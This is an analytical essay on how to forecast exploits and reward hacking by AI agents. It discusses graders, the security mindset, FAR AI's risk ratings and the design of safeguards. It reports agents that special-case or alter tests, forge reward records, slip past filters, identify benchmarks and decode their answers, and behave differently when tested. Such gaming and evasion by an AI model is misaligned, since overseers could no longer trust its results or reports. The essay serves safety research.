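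The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that a wide search against a weak grader is dangerous, but he asked how developers would give an agent the right values. Suppose an AI in training holds a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they mistake the picture for real diamonds. The AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. Similarly, the mother might end up with a son who values a challenge, takes ever harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thinks slightly wrong values can do as much harm as a slightly wrong grader, because the agent will pursue them just as hard.

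Shah also thinks a grader can have flaws and still be safe, provided the agent cannot find them. Developers could show the grader each plan and the reasoning behind it, and the grader could reject any plan that would make the AI much smarter without improving the grader too.

Steve Byrnes argued that the conflict remains even when the agent values diamonds directly, because the agent and its programmer may have different ideas of what counts as a diamond. The programmer may see a loophole in what the agent considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds. Byrnes thought Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to unclear writing and clarified the definition.

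Shah and Byrnes argue persuasively that an agent with its own values can still do something its developers did not want. But it would probably do something different from an agent that pursues grades. If the agent pursues grades, the forecaster should study what the grader overrates now. If it values an outcome, what the developers rewarded by mistake during training is more useful evidence. A forecaster who knows only that the grader is flawed can't tell which to study.

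### Predicting a result without the moves

People who assume an exploit sometimes say they do not need to know how a capable agent will get what it wants. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains when this is reasonable. Yudkowsky could not predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. If he tried, he would guess the best move he could see, and would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster. Yet he would confidently predict that Kasparov would beat the grandmaster.

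According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. A novice can't predict a chess program's moves but does know that the program won't knock over the board. A forecaster can likewise rule out some actions by knowing what a system is able to affect. The forecaster can rule out much less when an agent can run commands and use the internet.

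To predict the result, a forecaster has to know what the system is trying to achieve. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough and knows the city. If the friend secretly wanted to show him the harbour, the same skill and knowledge would take them there instead.

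One commenter on the essay found this unremarkable. A thermostat set to 20 degrees makes a room's temperature predictable, even though nobody can say when the heating will come on. But a thermostat's owner chooses its target, while an AI agent may end up pursuing something other than the reward its developers chose.

Another commenter pointed out that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although gravity isn't intelligent. Others replied that we can work out where the ball will go from how it moves at each point, without supposing that it has a goal. Forecasts based on an agent's habits are similar. If an agent special-cases tests because training strengthened that habit, the forecaster needs to know how common the habit was and how often it earned reward, and knowing the agent's goal would add little.

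Even a forecaster who knows an agent's goal can usually predict only the result. The table shows how much more the forecaster must know to predict a particular exploit by a very capable coding agent whose goal is to make its tests pass.

| What else the forecaster knows | What the forecaster can predict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The tests will pass |
| No correct program can pass them | The agent will cheat somehow |
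| The only way to cheat is to alter the test file | The agent will alter the test file |

A forecaster can predict that an agent will alter the test file if everything else it could do would fail, just as an observer can predict a strong chess player's move if only one move avoids checkmate. Zhong and colleagues created the situation in the second row with their contradictory tests, and the models still cheated in different ways. Few ordinary tasks come close to the situation in the third row.

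### Attackers who take the easiest way in

Computer security engineers assume that someone will look for flaws in their systems and use the easiest one. This is often right, even for flaws that nobody would hit by chance. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue for MIRI, gives an example. A program accepts one kilobyte of input, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of these, so random testing would almost certainly never find one, but an attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

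Yudkowsky carries this habit over to AI mainly because he thinks the attacker's hostility matters less than the search. Anything that selects strongly for a particular result can reach states that the designer never imagined. He accepts that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'". Designers should therefore ask whether the AI has some unexpected way to get more of whatever it is maximising.

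Yudkowsky also thinks people are bad at asking this. Inexperienced programmers often invent a code that combines a message with a short password repeated over and over. The code is easy to break, but they imagine an attacker who sees a jumble of characters and gives up. He thinks people who propose to control AIs by setting them against each other make the same mistake, because they don't try to think of ways the AIs could defeat the scheme.

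Assuming the exploit is good advice for finding weaknesses, and it can also support a forecast if the agent searches for them. In that case, the easiest exploit is the best guess, provided the forecaster can tell what the agent will find easy. Security engineers can use records of past break-ins to help judge what attackers find easy. Without similar records for agents, people may mistake the exploit that is easiest to imagine for the one that is easiest to carry out.

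### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay against counting arguments, rejects the comparison with security in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that most fields are unlike computer security, and machine learning especially so. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, and the model usually still works if they double its size and change nothing else. A rocket or an encryption method would probably fail if they made similar changes to it.

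Pope's central objection to applying the security mindset to AI training is that nobody is attacking the training process. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt to it. But gradient descent will not adapt to defeat a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time. Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he thinks developers should aim for training that never produces such an AI.

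A safeguard can lose its effect without an attacker, even though Pope is right that gradient descent has no plan to defeat anyone. Imagine that a coding agent cheats in 1,000 attempts. In 990 of them it uses a crude trick that a filter always catches, and in the other ten it uses a subtle trick that the filter always misses, so the filter catches 99% of the cheating. Training reinforces only the subtle trick. If that trick eventually appears in 1,000 attempts and the crude one in only ten, the filter will catch about 1% of the cheating.

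That result depends on the filter always missing the same trick. If it missed a random 1% of every kind of cheating, no trick would have an advantage, and training would probably discourage cheating because it would hardly ever earn reward. Developers can tell which case applies by reading a sample of the cheating the filter misses. If the examples look alike, developers should expect the filter to miss a larger share of the cheating as training continues.

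In a discussion of Pope's post, one commenter agreed that the laws of training are not "thinking back" at anyone, but said that the AI they produce might be. Developers choose the reward and the training data before they know what kind of AI will result, so they need to think about an adversary at that stage. Pope agreed that a security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists. The two still disagreed about what share of possible training set-ups would produce one, and neither could settle that by comparing AI with computer security.

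The post *training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* defends the security mindset without supposing that anything is hostile. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that the AI will never learn a certain kind of behaviour. If an assumption is false, a more powerful learner is more likely to discover the behaviour, so the developers would be safer with a weaker one. One of the post's examples is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who bred groups of insects and repeatedly selected the groups with the fewest adults. Although Wade faced no enemy, the selection worked in several ways at once. Some groups ate more of their own eggs and larvae, while others developed more slowly or became less fertile.

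A commenter replied that false assumptions can cause harm whether or not the system learns that they are false, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system might also notice that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it. Both points are fair. The post gives developers a reason to check their assumptions, but Wade's insects also show the risk of predicting a particular exploit from selection alone.

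A commenter on Arbital separated two assumptions that Yudkowsky tends to combine. One is that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well. The other is that any impressive use of gradient descent may produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter found the first easy to defend and the second much more speculative. Yudkowsky's side cited human evolution in reply, but that example shows only that such an outcome is possible.

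### Rating ability and incentive separately

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR AI, offers a more systematic way to justify assuming an exploit. Many proposals for making AI safe use a helper, a second AI that trains or checks the main one. The paper separately considers how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

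| Proposal | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a model of people's ratings | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistants or debates that help people judge the main system | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
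| Tools that only audit the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In the top two rows, the main system is trained to increase the helper's output, so fooling the helper is part of its training objective. An imitator only has to match its examples, and the nearest thing to an exploit would be copying them too closely. The amplified imitator has good information about its own weaknesses, but it has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail.

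An auditing tool gives no training signal, and the main system cannot practise against it. FAR AI still rated the system's incentive to exploit the tool as medium. Developers may use an audit to decide whether to stop or adjust a training run, which creates some pressure towards passing, and an AI with long-term goals might want to pass. FAR AI rated the system's ability to exploit the tool as low, but that may be out of date, since Claude Opus 4.6 has worked out which benchmark it was taking and decoded some of the answers.

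The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but they gave evidence that helpers have flaws to exploit. They and their colleagues had trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacking program used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 97% of its games against it. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit, because they are designed to withstand an opponent. The researchers knew of no machine learning system for a serious task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. They gave only a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transformed society.

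For the coding agent, rating ability and incentive separately makes the grading model a more plausible target than a reward log that training never reads. These ratings don't show whether the agent would use confident comments or some other trick, or whether it would happen to find any trick during training. FAR AI's table therefore justifies predicting where an exploit is likely, but predicting the exploit itself requires the kind of evidence that Lyu and colleagues collected.

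### Design assumptions and forecasts

When designing a safeguard, a developer can assume an exploit without believing it will happen. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of forging its reward record, which would cause a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. A safeguard that costs 5 and always works saves 15 on average, so the developer should buy it, even though there is a 98% chance that the agent wouldn't forge the record without the safeguard.

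A developer doesn't need an accurate forecast to justify a cheap safeguard. Two engineers who put the chance of forgery at 1% and 30% should both agree to spend the 5. The more a safeguard costs, the better the evidence the developer needs.

| Cost of the safeguard | Lowest chance of forgery that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 50% |

Paying 500 makes sense only if the chance of forgery is at least 50%. A developer who pays that much has to defend that forecast, because caution alone doesn't justify the price.

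The safeguard also has to prevent enough of the expected loss, which at a 2% chance of forgery means at least a quarter of it for a safeguard that costs 5. If the agent switches to another exploit that does as much harm, the safeguard prevents none of that loss. OpenAI's models found a new way to communicate within days of losing the old one, so developers should allow for such a switch when an agent seems to search for weaknesses.

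Yudkowsky gives another reason to fix an unlikely failure. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it, even if that would never happen during the mission. The crash would show that the software doesn't work the way they thought, so it may have other faults that matter more. He accepts that the makers of a word processor could reasonably wait for a customer to complain before fixing such a bug.

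Sometimes a good design removes the need for a forecast. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about how to monitor an AI that might improve itself overnight, someone doubted that it could improve so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, because the programmers could make the system pause for approval whenever it had improved by more than a set amount. That design would be safe at any speed of improvement, provided the measurement worked.

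Time and money for precautions are still limited. The commenter who separated Yudkowsky's two assumptions also pointed out that researchers who work on one possible failure neglect another. Some safety methods would fail for mundane reasons, such as making an AI 100 times as expensive to run. The commenter thought that anyone prioritizing a more exotic failure has to argue that it is more likely, easier to fix, or fatal to ignore. Expected loss is a reasonable way to compare failures, although for the worst outcomes both the probability and the loss may be little more than guesses.

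Developers should also keep the assumption out of their later reasoning. If they build a safeguard against forgery and then see a suspicious score, the chance of forgery before they examine that score is still 2%, because building the safeguard provided no evidence of forgery. A team that has spent a month designing against forged records may find this hard to remember, since imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely.

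### Exploits that a safeguard leaves open

Someone who guards against one imagined exploit may leave likelier ones open. The earlier forecast for the coding agent gave special-casing a 38% chance and forgery a 0.6% chance. If all the exploits in that forecast are independent, the chance of at least one is 63.3%. A perfect safeguard against forgery would reduce that only to 63.0%, though it may still be worth the money if forgery would do enormous harm.

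Arbital compares this mistake to building a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, where an attacker can walk around it. In the accompanying story, an engineer keeps a password on a machine in a fortress and proves that the machine only ever outputs "Yep" or "Nope". A cryptographer points out that the machine checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the right first character therefore takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker can work out the password by measuring the delays, without going near the fortress.

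More layers of the same defence may not help. In MIRI's dialogue, a philanthropist proposes encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. But a thief who can read the disk directly can get seven hidden keys almost as easily as one. It is better to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but cannot turn back into one, so that a thief gains much less by stealing the file.

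The coding agent's developer could similarly copy the finished program to another machine, run it there against different tests, and send the result directly to the training system, instead of protecting the test file and the reward record separately. Special-casing the visible tests, altering the test file and forging the record would then no longer increase the agent's reward. If this worked perfectly, only confident comments and unlisted exploits would remain, and the chance of at least one exploit would fall from 63% to 1 − 0.81 × 0.80, or about 35%. The developer would not need to know which of the three blocked exploits the agent would have used.

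Exotic exploits also tend to get more attention than they deserve. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that complex mathematical attacks make good academic papers, but attackers will probably get into most machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software. The incident at OpenAI fits that warning, since OpenAI's models repeatedly exploited flaws in an internal software system.

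### The burden of proof on good behaviour

Rejecting an unsupported prediction of an exploit does not show that the agent will behave as intended. The claim that it will is also a specific prediction, and anyone who relies on it needs evidence.

Security engineers put this burden on the designer. In *Security Mindset*, elspood, who has worked in computer security for more than 20 years, argues that a system will not have a safety feature unless someone designs it in. This is a little too strong for language models, which pick up some good behaviour from their training text without anyone planning it. But a developer who relies on that behaviour still has to check that the model has it.

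Critics of AI safety arguments place the burden of proof on people who predict catastrophe. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence. People who predict a catastrophe should have to support that prediction. If they fail, their critics have shown that one argument for danger is weak, but a company that wants to release an agent still needs evidence that the agent is safe.

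How much evidence the company needs depends on what it claims. Transluce found flagrant or highly consequential misbehaviour in nearly 2% of real coding sessions, so a developer with a similar agent could reasonably expect the next session to go without a serious incident. Showing that an agent will almost never misbehave takes much more evidence. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen attempts and find no exploits, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But an agent that did a million tasks at a rate just under 1% would still use exploits in nearly 10,000 of them.

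The reviewers would need about 300,000 attempts without an exploit to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. They would also have to recognise every exploit that occurred, including kinds that nobody had listed. If the agent can tell when someone is testing it, the reviewers may learn little about how it behaves the rest of the time, even from 300,000 clean tests.
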